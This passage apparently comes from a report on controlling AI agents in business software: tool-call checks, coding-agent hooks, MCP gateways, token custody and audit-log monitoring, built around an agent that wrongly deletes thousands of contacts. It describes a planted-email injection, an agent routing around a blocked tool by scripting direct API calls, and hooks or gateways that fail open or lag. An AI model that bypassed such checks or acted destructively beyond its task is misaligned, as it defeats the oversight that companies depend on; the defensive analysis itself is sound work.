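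The invoice scenario also exposes a weakness in the argument for this kind of check. The attacker's email started the agent without any request from an employee. A service that compared the search with the request would find a match, because the email asked for a search. The search is wrong because the company set up the agent to handle only invoices and simple finance questions, and the interface has no documented field for those limits. Defender may be able to get the agent's instructions from elsewhere in Microsoft's systems. Another vendor's service would have to recognize the hidden text as an attack or rely on rules that the customer wrote for that agent.

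When Defender blocks a call, it notifies the user and raises an alert for the security team. According to Microsoft's *Protect your environment in real-time during agent runtime*, the alerts depend on a separate connection to Microsoft 365. Without that connection, Defender still blocks suspicious calls, but the alerts don't appear in its portal, so the security team could easily miss a sustained attack.

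### Hooks in coding agents

Coding agents have a similar mechanism called a hook, a program or web service that the agent's software calls at a fixed point in its work. Besides writing code on a developer's machine, these agents push it to GitHub and can reach a customer database through MCP.

Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI developer Anthropic, runs one kind of hook before each tool call. In Anthropic's example, the agent is about to run a command that deletes a folder and everything in it. Claude Code passes the command to the hook, a short script that finds the text of a forced deletion and returns "deny". Claude Code then cancels the command and gives the model the reason. Hooks also work with MCP tools, so a company could write one hook that covers every tool whose name starts with "delete". The hook selects tools by a name pattern, and a pattern that contains only an MCP server's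 name, without a wildcard, matches none of that server's tools.

GitHub offers hooks for its Copilot coding agents, both on a developer's machine and in GitHub's cloud. The table compares both companies' hooks with Copilot Studio's interface.

| | Copilot Studio | Claude Code | GitHub Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the check receives | The tool call, the conversation and recent tool outputs | The tool call and the location of the conversation file | The tool call |
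| Possible answers | Allow or block | Allow, deny, ask the user or change the inputs | Allow, deny, ask the user or change the inputs |
| Time limit | 1 second | 10 minutes by default | 30 seconds by default |
| If time runs out | The tool runs by default | The call goes on to the normal permission checks, unless the hook's settings block it | The call always goes on to the normal permission checks |
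| After a block | The agent stops | The model receives the reason and continues | The model receives the reason and continues |

Hooks can give more useful answers than a service connected to Copilot Studio. A hook could remove the hacker's address from Microsoft's email and let the message go to John Doe. It could also ask the user about the first deletion in the running example, which amounts to a hold. Asking requires someone to be present, so GitHub's cloud agent treats "ask" as "deny".

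Hooks get less information, however. A GitHub hook receives the tool's name and inputs but not the conversation, so it has little more basis than Salesforce for judging whether a contact is a duplicate. According to the software vendor Morph, a Claude Code hook receives the path of the conversation file. A script on the developer's machine can open that file and read what the user asked for, but a web service elsewhere would receive only the path.

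The last row of the table matters because a model that continues after a refusal may try another route. If a hook blocks the tool that deletes contacts, the model could write a script that calls Salesforce's programming interface instead, if it has a suitable token. The hook would then have to recognize the deletion inside a shell command, which could be written in many ways. Anthropic recommends its permission system for hard prohibitions because a hook can't always determine what a command will run. Copilot Studio avoids this problem by stopping the agent, but this also leaves any remaining legitimate work unfinished.

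Hooks can also fail by accident. If the path to a hook's script contains a typo, Claude Code shows an error and, by default on most systems, continues without the check. An administrator can make such failures block the call. In GitHub's version, a crashed script blocks the call, but a hook that runs as a web service lets the call continue if the connection fails.

Both companies let administrators install hooks that a developer can't switch off, but GitHub supports this only for the agent on the developer's machine. By default, its cloud agent loads hooks only from files in the code project. Anyone who can change those files can change the check, so a business that uses the agent should at least protect the files with the branch rules it uses for its code.

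### Dependence on the platform

A customer can use this kind of check only if the agent's vendor provides an interface for it. Defender, for example, can now inspect coding agents through their hooks. Microsoft's documentation for this preview lists two supported agents, Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot command-line tool. Defender scans the user's prompt, the tool call and the tool's response for prompt injection. Scanning the response improves on Copilot Studio's interface, because Defender can catch a planted instruction before the model acts on it. These scans would not help the manager in the running example, because no planted instruction caused the agent's mistake.

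Vendors can also change the terms. Microsoft announced that from July 1, 2026, its security features for Copilot Studio agents would require a license for Agent 365, its product for managing agents. For companies already using Agent 365, rules set to block would stop blocking on that date until an administrator defined them again in a new menu. The announcement is also hard to follow, because it lists real-time protection for Copilot Studio among the features that customers without the license would lose, but describes the same protection as unchanged for customers who continue to use it through an older Defender product.

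A regular test would reveal a lapse of this kind. Palo Alto supplies a test phrase for its service that should always produce a block, and a company could send it to one of its agents every week. Users of other services could ask their vendor for something similar or write a harmless test rule of their own.

The dependence may ease. Any security vendor can support Copilot Studio's interface, so a customer can switch security services and keep the same agents. GitHub's command-line tool reads hook settings from Claude Code's configuration files, so a company can write some of its checks once for both. Microsoft (2026) has extended Defender's check to the Agent 365 tooling gateway, in preview as of April 2026. None of this helps with an agent whose vendor offers no interface. A company would have to keep that agent away from sensitive systems or check its actions somewhere else.

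### What the security company learns

The information that makes this check useful is often confidential. In the running example, the agent first queries the customer database, and the security checks on later tool calls can include the results. The security service may therefore receive the names, email addresses and phone numbers of thousands of customers. A company that connected the service to keep its customer list from leaking would be sending that list to another company. The service would also receive the conversation, which might discuss a dismissal or a planned acquisition.

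Microsoft describes the data sharing as "not customizable", so the customer can't choose which parts to send. It advises companies to enable the feature only if they are comfortable sharing the data, and warns that another provider may process or store it outside the customer's region. An administrator can disconnect the service at any time, but that also removes the protection.

CrowdStrike's service logs the user's latest message, the conversation history and the tool's inputs, although it bases its verdict only on the tool's name and inputs. A customer can set it to log only metadata, and probably should unless investigators need the conversations. Zenity has separate addresses for Europe and the United States, which may help a European company concerned about where its data goes, but the customer still has to trust Zenity with the content.

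Defender adds the least exposure for a company that already runs its agents and keeps its files with Microsoft. The extra exposure is much larger with a vendor that would otherwise have no access to the data. Copilot Studio allows different services for different environments, the separate areas where a company builds and runs its agents. So a company could use an outside vendor for its public chatbot and Defender for the agents that handle personnel records.

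A company could also run the check itself. A hook that runs as a script on the developer's machine doesn't have to send data to anyone else, and a company can write its own service for Copilot Studio. The company would then have to keep that service running at all hours and make sure it answers every call within a second.

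## Routing agent traffic through a gateway

A company can also run the check on its own server, called a gateway, between its agents and its applications. Agents that use MCP send their tool calls in the same format, so one gateway can apply the same rules to Claude's calls to Salesforce and Cursor's calls to GitHub. A company with fifty applications could then write many of its rules once and wouldn't have to wait for each agent's vendor to offer an interface for outside checks.

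Cloudflare, whose network carries and filters internet traffic for other companies, came to this design through its own use of agents. In *WriteGuard*, Roe-Meschke and Johnson describe an internal portal that grew from 13 MCP servers in April to 27. All the servers began as read-only. Before Cloudflare let agents write, it wanted limits that didn't depend on how each employee had set up an agent, because confirmation prompts vary between clients and users can turn them off. Building the limits into the server for GitLab, its code store, would have meant building them again for its ticketing system, its wiki and Google Workspace.

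Amazon Web Services (AWS) makes a similar case for AgentCore, its platform for running agents. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* advises customers to treat the language model as an untrusted actor, since an error or a planted instruction can change its plan. Checks written into each agent and tool are more reliable than instructions to the model, but auditors have to find and read all of them. AWS therefore puts one checkpoint outside the agents and the tools.

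Companies have bought similar gateways for employee traffic since the early 2010s. These products, called cloud access security brokers, sit between employees and SaaS applications and can, for example, block the upload of a customer list to an unapproved file store. Brokers that intercepted traffic had to interpret each application's own web requests, and a redesign of the application could break their rules. MCP calls are much easier to interpret because each one has a tool name and labeled inputs.

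### One deletion through the gateway

Suppose the sales manager's agent connects to a gateway instead of directly to Salesforce. The order of the steps varies between products, but a deletion goes roughly like this:

1. The gateway checks the token that came with the request. This token is for the gateway, not for Salesforce, and it identifies the manager. The request also gives the client's name and version, although the client fills these in itself.
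2. The gateway chooses the tenant, which is a customer's separate area within an application. A company may have one Salesforce tenant for live data and another for testing.
3. It reads the tool's name and inputs, which in this case are a deletion tool, the record type "contact" and an ID.
4. It sends these details to the decision service, which replies with allow, block or, in some products, hold.
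5. If the answer is to allow, the gateway attaches a Salesforce token and forwards the call. If the answer is to block, it returns an error and Salesforce never receives the request.
6. Salesforce's reply comes back through the gateway, which can remove data from it before the agent receives it.

A gateway can improve security by controlling which tenant an agent's requests go to. SecureAuth's *Microsoft 365 Work IQ*, an identity vendor's guide, describes a gateway that builds the addresses for mail, calendars and files from the tenant ID in the user's sign-in token. Because the agent doesn't supply the address, a planted instruction can't make this gateway save a file to an attacker's tenant.

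For step 3, the July 2026 revision of MCP requires clients to put the tool's name in a header, one of the labeled lines that precede the body of a web request. Model Context Protocol (2026) presents this as a way for gateways to authorize calls without reading the body. The header is enough to enforce a rule that no agent may delete contacts, but to enforce a rule about particular contacts, the gateway has to read the contact's ID in the body. Relying on the header is also safe only if the server refuses calls whose body names a different tool.

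The gateway can intervene even before the agent attempts a call. When a client requests the list of tools, AWS's gateway leaves out any tool that its policies would always block, so the model never receives that tool's description. If the company had barred deletion, the manager's agent would have had to report that it couldn't remove the duplicates, or else use the update tool to blank them out.

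Copilot Studio's interface does not check a tool's result before it reaches the model. Filtering results at a gateway closes this gap. Akto, a security vendor, connects its checks to AWS's gateway so that they cover tool results as well as tool calls. A check on results could find an instruction planted in a contact's notes field before the model reads it.

### Keeping the application's token

In the usual MCP setup, the client holds the Salesforce token. If a gateway only inspected traffic, the agent could write a short script that uses that token to send deletions directly to Salesforce. Because the agent could bypass the gateway's check, the check would not meet Anderson's requirement that the system invoke it on every access.

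If only the gateway holds the token, a script that bypasses the gateway cannot sign in. Controlling the token is therefore more important than inspecting the traffic. A gateway with the only token can stop a deletion even if its rules are crude, but without control of the token, even excellent rules work only while the agent keeps using the gateway.

Keeping the Salesforce token at the gateway also limits what an attacker can do with a token stolen from the client. An attacker could still copy the client's token for the gateway, but Salesforce would reject it because it is for another server, and the gateway would still apply the company's rules to requests made with it. The Model Context Protocol also forbids token passthrough, in which a server forwards the token it received to another service, so the gateway needs a separate token for Salesforce.

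AWS's *Set up outbound authorization for your gateway* lists several ways to get one:

- The gateway can sign in with its own credentials. This suits an agent that acts for itself, but Salesforce's hosted servers don't allow it.
- The user can give consent in a browser, as in ordinary OAuth, and the gateway keeps the resulting token.
- The gateway can exchange the user's token for a new one that is valid for one application and carries the identities of both the user and the agent. This is the delegation that Arcjet recommends, but the application has to accept such tokens.

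AWS keeps the tokens in an encrypted store. *Provide identity and credential management for agent applications with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* explains that the store checks every token request separately, even those from inside the same system, to protect users from "malicious or misbehaving agent code". AgentCore has ready-made connections for Salesforce, GitHub, Google and Slack, among others.

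Akeyless, a vendor that manages passwords and keys, replaces stored credentials with temporary ones. According to Help Net Security's *Akeyless adds real-time enforcement for AI agents in production*, the Akeyless gateway creates a short-lived identity on the target system for the agent to work under. Akeyless claims that a compromised agent then has nothing to leak. That may be true of credentials, but the agent can still leak any customer records it has read.

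This works only if the gateway holds the only suitable token. If the manager could connect another chat assistant directly to Salesforce, that assistant would get its own token. A Salesforce administrator can prevent this by registering the gateway as the only outside product and accepting its connections only from the gateway's network addresses. Other applications may not offer such controls, and an agent that works through a browser bypasses the gateway without needing a token.

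### What identity standards add

Under ordinary OAuth, each employee approves each connection. The Agentic AI Foundation says this is the wrong model for a company, where administrators should decide which outside applications agents may use. Enterprise-Managed Authorization, an extension to the Model Context Protocol (MCP), moves the decision to the company's identity provider, the service employees use to sign in to work applications. The MCP project describes the extension as stable and names Anthropic, Microsoft and Okta among its adopters.

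The extension builds on *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant*, a draft internet standard by Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell (2026). A program sends the identity provider proof that the employee has signed in. If company policy permits the connection, the identity provider returns a signed statement, which the program exchanges for an access token at the application's authorization server. The employee doesn't see a consent screen. Access depends on the employee's role and group memberships, so when the manager moves to another department, an administrator can end the agent's access to the customer database from one place.

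Like OAuth consent, this decision covers a whole connection. The identity provider would let the manager's agent into Salesforce but wouldn't check any of the 4,000 deletions. These standards therefore complement a gateway but can't replace its check on each call.

The July 2026 revision also tightened part of OAuth. A client must now verify which authorization server issued a code before redeeming it, and it may not reuse one server's client credentials with another. These rules matter more to a gateway than to a single agent because a gateway may use a different authorization server for every application, which gives an attacker more chances to make it mistake one server for another.

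### Dividing enforcement from decision

Obsidian Security's *MCP Gateway vs Decision Engine* (August 2026) argues that gateways can't make good decisions by themselves. It gives the example of a user with no Salesforce license who invokes an agent that a Salesforce administrator built. The agent runs with the administrator's access and retrieves records that the user should never see, but the gateway receives an ordinary call with valid credentials. Obsidian's decision service keeps a map of agents, accounts and permissions, so it can compare what the agent can reach with what the user may see. The gateway sends the service the agent's ID, the user, the tool and the target data, and the service answers "allow," "approve" (in effect, a hold) or "block."

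The same article stated that Obsidian was not a gateway and did not build one. Elsewhere, Obsidian Security described proxies as a bottleneck and a single point of failure, but later in 2026 it announced its own, the MCP Security Proxy. According to Help Net Security's *Obsidian expands AI agent security with runtime policy enforcement*, the proxy identifies the user, routes the call to the right tenant, keeps the application's token out of the client and checks each call before it runs. Obsidian may have built it because too few customers had a gateway that could request its verdicts.

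For customers who have their own gateway, Obsidian announced the Policy Decision API at the same time. The gateway sends each action to Obsidian and enforces the decision it gets back. Cloudflare's portal for MCP servers works with Obsidian's proxy, and Cloudflare customers can also connect its gateway to the API. A company could therefore change either its gateway or its rules without changing the other.

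WriteGuard makes simpler decisions. Cloudflare gives each tool a risk tier, from read-only to critical, and can switch any tool off. For GitLab, reads pass through unchanged. Comments on a proposed code change also go through, but WriteGuard labels them as written by an agent on behalf of a particular person, which helps with the problem of agents' actions being logged as the employee's. Merging the change usually starts a deployment, so Cloudflare has switched the merge tool off for agents and logs any attempt to use it. WriteGuard is in private beta for customers.

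The tiers depend on who assigns them. Cloudflare lists bulk deletion as critical, but the agent in the running example deletes one record per call. An administrator who rated the single-record delete tool as an ordinary write would let all 4,000 deletions through.

AWS combines the gateway and the decision service in one product and made the policy part generally available in March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). The gateway blocks every call that no policy permits. Customers can add interceptors, small programs of their own that run before and after each call.

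HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026), a repost of an AWS article, uses an insurance company to show how these parts fit together. The company wants users in the European Union to get summaries of claims but never individual claims. AWS's policies can't look up a user's location, so the gateway first runs an interceptor that finds the location and adds it to the call. The gateway then applies the policy, which reads the location and blocks the call if necessary.

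Microsoft's Agent 365 tooling gateway has an admin page that lists MCP servers for Outlook, Teams, SharePoint and other Microsoft 365 services. Microsoft documents two actions on that page, blocking a tool and unblocking it. An administrator could stop agents from using the Outlook server, but couldn't use this page to allow emails to colleagues and block emails to strangers. That finer control would have to come from the Defender check in preview for the same gateway. Microsoft also records the tools agents used, with their inputs and results, so security staff can search the calls afterward.

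| Gateway | What decides | Possible results |
|---|---|---|
| AWS AgentCore | The customer's policies, with its own interceptors | Allow or block; interceptors can also change the call or the reply |
| Cloudflare's portal with WriteGuard | A fixed setting for each tool | Allow, allow with a label, or block |
| Obsidian's proxy, or a customer's gateway that calls Obsidian | Obsidian's decision service | Allow, hold for approval where supported, or block |
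| Microsoft's Agent 365 tooling gateway | An administrator's list of blocked tools, with Defender in preview | Allow or block |

### What the gateway can learn about a contact

In the running example, the gateway receives 4,000 valid deletion requests, and nothing in them distinguishes a duplicate from a live customer.

The gateway can still count an agent's actions, and unlike Salesforce it can apply one limit across several applications. With a limit of 100 deletions an hour, it would let an agent delete 60 contacts in Salesforce and 40 files in Google Drive, then block the next deletion. AWS's policies don't keep running totals, so an AWS customer would have to write the counter as an interceptor.

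A company can better answer the objection by giving the gateway more information. An interceptor could look up each contact in Salesforce and add a field for whether it has an open opportunity or recent emails, overwriting anything the agent had put there. A policy could then block the deletion of contacts that have either. This would save the same 3,000 contacts as the flow inside Salesforce, but it would need an extra query for every deletion and take more work to build. The flow also covers browser-operated agents.

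The extra work makes more sense when the decision depends on data from several systems. A contact may have no open opportunity in Salesforce but an unpaid invoice in the accounting software. Salesforce can't check for the invoice unless the company copies that data into it, but a gateway's decision service could query both systems.

Obsidian says its service uses identity systems, personnel records, application permissions and labels that customers supply. In its example, a rule blocks agents from highly sensitive files unless they are acting for someone on the executive team. Personnel records would be useful if a salesperson had resigned and an agent began exporting contacts under that person's name. They wouldn't help much with the manager's cleanup, because the manager is a current employee who is allowed to delete contacts. A sensitivity label wouldn't help either, since a duplicate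 contact and a live one would normally have the same label.

The gateway still lacks the manager's instruction. Saviynt tells SC Media that its gateway takes an agent's intended purpose into account, giving the example of an agent that may update contact details only during business hours. Such a rule usefully reflects what the company set the agent up to do, but an MCP call has no standard field for what the user just asked.

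Akto documents a setup with one gateway between the user and the agent and another between the agent and its tools, so the same program can check both the conversation and the tool calls. In principle, that program could compare each deletion with the request to remove duplicates, though the company would have to match the calls to the conversation itself. The company would also have to run the agent on a platform that allows a gateway in front of it, as AWS does. It can't easily do this with a chat assistant rented from another company.

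### Delay, outages and stolen tokens

The gateway does not have to add much delay. AWS says evaluating a policy takes under a millisecond, which would add less than four seconds to 4,000 deletions. Interceptors take longer, especially when AWS has to start one that has been idle. Obsidian says a well-built decision service answers within a second and usually much faster. At a full second each, the checks would add about 67 minutes to the twenty-minute job. These are the vendors' own figures, so a customer should measure the delay with its own rules and lookups.

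A company can reduce the delay by checking fewer calls. WriteGuard passes reads through unchanged and sends its log entries separately, so the agent doesn't wait for them. But exempting reads would leave the company unprotected against data disclosure.

The risk of an outage is more serious, and keeping the agents' tokens in the gateway makes it worse. If the gateway stops working, every agent behind it loses access to every application at once, because none has its own token. Employees can still work by hand, but the outage would quickly disrupt a company that relies on agents for invoices or customer support.

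The usual protection is to run several copies of the gateway. The July 2026 revision of MCP makes this easier because each request now carries everything a server needs to handle it, so any copy can take any request. But the copies need a shared place to keep a running count. If ten copies each enforced their own limit of 100 deletions, the agent could delete up to 1,000 contacts.

A mistake in a gateway's rules can also stop agents in every application behind it, whereas a mistake in a Salesforce flow affects only Salesforce. AWS therefore recommends starting in a mode that records each decision but blocks nothing. Obsidian suggests taking inventory for two to four weeks before enforcing any rules. The gateway's reach is useful in an emergency. A new rule that forbids an action takes effect immediately on AWS's gateway, so security staff could stop the manager's agent in every application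 behind it without first finding out which tokens the agent uses.

The strongest objection to a gateway is probably that it stores everyone's credentials in one place. An attacker who breaks into its token store may get every user's access to every connected system, whereas if each client holds its own tokens, breaking into a manager's laptop gives only that manager's access. Encrypting the tokens helps if the attacker copies the store, but much less if the attacker controls the gateway, which must be able to decrypt the tokens to use them.

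Custody is still likely to be the better choice for most companies, because a security team can guard one store more closely than hundreds of laptops. The team should also make the store less useful to an attacker by shortening Salesforce's year-long connections before collecting hundreds of them there. If the gateway exchanges tokens for each application as needed, it doesn't have to keep a long-lived token for every user, although an attacker who controlled the gateway could still request new ones until the break-in ended.

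Tokens can also end up outside the store. In AWS's insurance example, the interceptor adds temporary credentials to the tool's inputs so that the MCP server can use them. Any later step that logs those inputs would also save the credentials, unless it was set to leave them out. WriteGuard's log omits values that it classifies as secret.

Because the gateway and decision service are separate, a company can run its own gateway and call Obsidian for verdicts without sharing its tokens. Obsidian's decision service needs information about the agent, user, tool and data involved, but not the Salesforce token. If the company uses Obsidian's proxy instead, it has to trust Obsidian with both the tokens and the verdicts.

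## Watching application logs and revoking access

If the sales manager connects an assistant to an application without going through the gateway, the security team may not know that the assistant exists. But the application still records what the assistant does, and some vendors base their protection on those records.

Mitiga, one of these vendors, argues that customers have to rely on the service's own logs. On its own computers, a company can run security software alongside the programs it monitors, and investigators can copy the disk afterward, but a customer can't install anything inside another firm's service. In Help Net Security's *Mitiga unveils Agentic Runtime Security for cloud, SaaS, identity, and AI protection*, the company's technology chief, Ofer Maor, says that in such services "the only signal is the audit trail the platform emits". This holds only for agents that neither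 a gateway nor the agent's own platform covers, since either one can also supply information.

### From a log entry to a revoked token

Log monitoring is a repeating cycle:

1. The monitoring tool collects new log entries from each application.
2. It links each entry to a user, an access token and, if possible, an agent.
3. It compares the entries with fixed rules, such as a limit of 100 deletions in ten minutes, or with the agent's past behavior.
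4. If something looks wrong, the tool or a member of the security team revokes the token, ends the session or suspends the account.

In step 4, the team can stop the agent without interrupting the manager's work by revoking both the agent's access token and its refresh token. An agent that works through the manager's browser has no token of its own, so the team has to end the manager's web session instead. Suspending the manager's account locks out the manager and stops every agent that uses the account.

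Some monitoring tools can revoke access automatically. CrowdStrike says its Falcon Shield product can disable an agent or a user through the application's programming interface and open a ticket at the same time. A tool that does this needs administrator rights in every application it covers, which makes it a valuable target for attackers.

### What one log entry contains

A tool can revoke the agent's token alone if it can tell which token the agent used. In Salesforce, that depends on which log the tool reads. Salesforce documents a log file for its REST API, one of the interfaces that programs use. Each entry contains the time, user ID, session, network address, kind of request, type of record and connected app's ID, but has no field for an agent. A deletion in the running example would appear under the manager's ID, but the app's ID would show whether Claude or Cursor made it if the administrator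 had registered them separately.

The agent is harder to identify in Salesforce's faster records. Salesforce's *Query Event Log Data for Security and Performance Insights* describes Event Log Objects, which provide many of the same events in near real time. But the fields in Salesforce's *RestApiEventLog*, the faster version of the REST log, don't include the connected app. Salesforce's *ApiEvent* describes another fast record, whose app field is blank if the user already has an active token. A tool can partly make up for this by using the session key, which is in both versions of the REST log. Once the slower log has linked a session to Claude, the tool can recognize that session in the faster one, but a session that began ten minutes ago would not be in the slower log yet and would still be unidentified.

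GitHub's *Audit log events for agents* says that an entry for an agent's action has a field confirming that the actor is an agent, an ID for the agent's session and the name of the person who initiated the action. The page explains how to filter for Copilot but doesn't mention agents from other companies, which investigators can trace by token instead. According to GitHub's *About token data in the audit log for an enterprise*, entries for actions outside the website include a hash of the token, a fixed code computed from it. Investigators can search for this hash to find everything done with a stolen or misused token. Customers can also stream a record of API requests to their own tools, which GitHub's *Audit log streaming of API requests is generally available* (2025) recommends for spotting unusual activity.

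Microsoft 365 records a lot of detail but spreads it over several logs. In *Investigating suspicious AI workflows in Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, Graeber had a test agent email an outside address about an invoice on a user's behalf, then traced the email. The mail record contained the agent's and user's IDs, the recipient, the subject line and the access token's ID. The network address it listed belonged to Microsoft, so it didn't reveal where the request came from. Graeber used the token's ID to find the request in a second log, which had the real network address, and the sign-in in a third, which had the agent's name.

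This worked less well for an agent acting on its own. In another test in the same series, Graeber had such an agent add a credential to the template for other agents. Microsoft's audit record labeled the actor "notAgentic" and contained no token ID, so Graeber had to match it to the other logs by the agent's ID and the time. Two records of this action had timestamps 59 seconds apart. In the running example, the agent would make almost 200 deletions in that interval, so matching by time could easily link a deletion to the wrong request. The feature was in preview in May 2026, and Microsoft may have corrected the label since then.

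Google's *Run a search in the audit and investigation tool* describes a log for agents built in Workspace Studio, Google Workspace's own automation tool. For outside agents, Google Cloud's *Audit logs for Google Workspace* describes a log that records the app's name and the user each time someone authorizes an outside app.

| Application | Does the log separate an agent's action from its user's? |
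|---|---|
| Salesforce | Partly, by connected app or the separate category for MCP traffic, though not in every record |
| GitHub | Yes for Copilot; for other agents, by the token or the OAuth app |
| Microsoft 365 | Yes in Graeber's test of an agent acting for a user; the audit record mislabeled the agent acting on its own |
| Google Workspace | Its own agents have a separate log; for others, the tool has to work from the app's authorization |

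None of these fields helps much with a browser-operated agent.

### Comparing an agent with its own past

Many monitoring tools compare an agent's actions with a baseline, a profile of what it normally does. Reco's *AI Agent Behavior Monitoring Detecting Real-Time Anomalies*, a vendor's product page, describes a baseline for each agent that covers its usual timing, volume of work, data and order of actions. For example, the tool raises an alert if the agent opens data it has never used before or performs hundreds of repetitive actions in a short time. Reco argues that fixed signatures of known threats can't catch a manipulated agent.

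Like recorded permissions, a baseline suits an agent with one job. If an agent that files expense claims suddenly reads the customer list, something has probably gone wrong. The manager's assistant is harder to judge because it might summarize meetings on Monday and remove duplicate contacts on Tuesday. Its first cleanup would depart from the baseline and trigger an alert to the security team even if every deletion were correct. Someone would then have to check whether the contacts were duplicates while the agent kept deleting them.

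If the log doesn't separate the agent's actions from the manager's, the baseline mixes the two. Speed can still help identify the agent's actions, since nobody deletes 200 contacts a minute by hand. Reco updates its baselines as agents and their work change. This limits false alarms, but if an agent goes wrong gradually, its bad behavior can become part of the baseline. Reco doesn't publish how many harmful actions its baselines catch or how many harmless ones they flag.

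### How late the entries arrive

The monitoring tool can't compare anything until it has the log entry, and the wait varies widely. According to Salesforce's *Query or View Hourly Event Log Files*, customers should expect an event to appear three to six hours after it happens, and sometimes later. "Hourly" refers to the period each file covers. The daily files take at least a day.

In 2022, Microsoft replaced its published table of audit log delays with a statement that records from core services such as Exchange and SharePoint typically take 60 to 90 minutes to appear, with no guarantee, according to michev.info's *Microsoft 365/Azure AD audit logs and reports latency data*. A Microsoft training page still gives a range of 30 minutes to 24 hours. Sign-in records are faster. In a single test, ogmini (2025), a digital forensics blogger, signed in to a Microsoft account and kept refreshing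 the log until the entry appeared after about four minutes.

Google's *Data retention and lag times* lists a lag of a couple of minutes for Drive events and a couple of hours for token events. So if an employee connects a new agent and it immediately starts deleting files, the security team could learn about the deletions long before the agent's token events appear in the log.

The monitoring tool can add its own delay. According to *Why are my GitHub Audit logs showing a latency of 10-15 minutes*, a support page from the security-monitoring vendor Panther, GitHub's entries usually become available within a few minutes. Panther checks GitHub for new entries every minute but then takes around ten more minutes to process them.

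Application logs can miss events, so a log with no suspicious entries is only weak evidence that agents did nothing wrong. Salesforce's *Using Event Monitoring* warns that log files "aren't a system of record for user activity" and can have gaps after an outage. Google says that in rare cases it may not report an event. GitHub checks each log stream once a day, and according to its *Streaming the audit log for your enterprise*, customers have six days to fix a misconfigured stream before they risk losing events.

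### How long a revoked token keeps working

Revocation doesn't always take effect at once. Some applications issue a random string as a token and look it up in a database on every request. If an administrator deletes the entry, the next request fails. Other applications accept signed tokens that contain the user's identity, the scope and an expiry time. The application can verify the signature without contacting the server that issued the token, which is fast, but it may keep accepting a token after it has been revoked. In that case, revoking the refresh token only prevents the client from getting another access token, and the current one works until it expires. Microsoft's ordinary access tokens last 60 to 90 minutes by default.

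Continuous access evaluation shortens this wait by letting the identity provider notify an application about changes after sign-in. When an administrator disables the manager's account or revokes its sessions, the identity provider sends an event to the application, which then rejects the token even though it hasn't expired. Microsoft says the event can take up to 15 minutes to reach its services. With this protection in place, Microsoft issues tokens that can last up to 28 hours, so a missed event could leave an agent connected for much longer than it would without continuous access evaluation.

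Continuous access evaluation works only if both the application and the client support it, and a company shouldn't assume that its agents do. Microsoft's sign-in log records whether a token uses it. In Graeber's tests, the value was "True" for the agent acting on its own but "False" for the one that sent an email on a user's behalf. The manager's assistant works in the same way as the agent that sent the email.

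Microsoft's mechanism works mainly among its own services. The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework, which became a final standard in September 2025, lets different companies exchange such events in a common format. A related standard defines the events, such as a session ending or a user's credentials changing. If Salesforce and Google both accepted these events from a company's identity provider, the provider could notify both at once when the security team cut off the manager's session. But each application decides how to respond, and the standards set no deadline for it to start rejecting requests. A customer can measure the delay by revoking a test token and timing how long calls with it still succeed.

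### Counting the lost records

These delays add up, so a company can estimate the damage in advance:

*records lost = deletion rate × (log delay + detection delay + revocation delay)*

As a hypothetical example, suppose the log entry for the first wrong deletion takes five minutes to arrive, the tool takes one minute to detect the problem, and revocation takes two minutes. At 200 deletions a minute, the agent deletes 1,600 contacts in those eight minutes, leaving 2,400. The formula assumes that the first deletion triggers an alert. If the alert requires 100 deletions, the agent deletes 1,700 contacts.

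The next table replaces the invented log delay with documented delays. It keeps the invented three minutes for detection and revocation, and assumes an agent works through 4,000 items in each application at the same speed. Contentful, which published *Introducing near real-time audit logs*, sells software for managing website content.

| Log | Documented delay | Total delay | Items lost |
|---|---|---|---|
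| Google Drive | A couple of minutes, taken as 2 | 5 minutes | 1,000 |
| Contentful | About 5 minutes | 8 minutes | 1,600 |
| GitHub, read through Panther | 10 to 15 minutes | 13 to 18 minutes | 2,600 to 3,600 |
| Microsoft 365 core services | 60 to 90 minutes | 63 to 93 minutes | All 4,000 |
| Salesforce hourly log files | 3 to 6 hours | More than 3 hours | All 4,000 |

With Salesforce's log files, the agent finishes its work hours before the tool receives the first entry. Slow revocation can do the same damage. Even if logging and detection were instant, the agent would get through 3,000 records during a 15-minute wait for continuous access evaluation, and through every record if it had an ordinary token with an hour left.

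A company that wants to protect Salesforce this way should therefore use its faster activity records. Salesforce's *Change Data Capture* describes a near-real-time feed of changes to data. According to Salesforce's *ChangeEventHeader Fields*, a deletion event in this feed contains the contact's ID, the time and the user, but it identifies the client only if the client has supplied its own ID. Salesforce doesn't give a figure for "near real time". If logging, detection and revocation each took five seconds, the agent would delete only 50 contacts. Responding that quickly would require full automation and a token that stops working as soon as it is revoked.

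A Transaction Security Policy may be an even better option, because it might block some deletions before they happen. Salesforce's documentation is contradictory on this point. It says ApiEvent covers only read-only calls, but its list of operations for ApiEvent includes two kinds of deletion, and a note mentions security policies that a deletion triggers. An administrator should therefore try the policy with a test contact.

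The rate of harm matters as much as the delays. An agent that deleted five contacts a minute would need more than thirteen hours to delete 4,000, so even the hourly log files could limit the loss to between about 900 and 1,800. But when an agent leaks data, revoking its access may come too late, because a single query can copy the whole customer list. The agent in Graeber's test sent its email 20 seconds after it received its token, too soon for any log with a delay of minutes to help stop it.

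### Vendors' claims of real-time protection

A tool may analyze a log entry within a second of receiving it, but the application releases the entry only after the delays described above, and by then the action has usually taken place. Mitiga says it detects attacks in real time from logs and contains them "before anything bad happens", which the delays make impossible in general. Its narrower claim, that it can revoke sessions and block calls during an attack, is plausible when the attack lasts longer than the delays.

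Reco's page is inconsistent about how quickly the product acts. Reco promises alerts "in minutes, not months", which matches the speed of the faster logs. Elsewhere on the page, it says it enforces policy in real time across all connected applications, and criticizes tools that only monitor because the action is over before they raise an alert. Reco doesn't explain how it stops an action inside an application. It may use something other than logs, such as an interface for checking each tool call before it runs, but a buyer should ask which applications offer one.

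Microsoft distinguishes monitoring from blocking more clearly. It lists one Defender feature for monitoring Copilot Studio agents through audit logs and another for blocking harmful actions, with separate setup instructions for each.

A buyer can test any of these products by having an agent delete 1,000 dummy contacts in a test account and counting how many remain after the tool cuts the agent off. The count reflects every delay, whichever company is responsible.

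### Why companies monitor logs anyway

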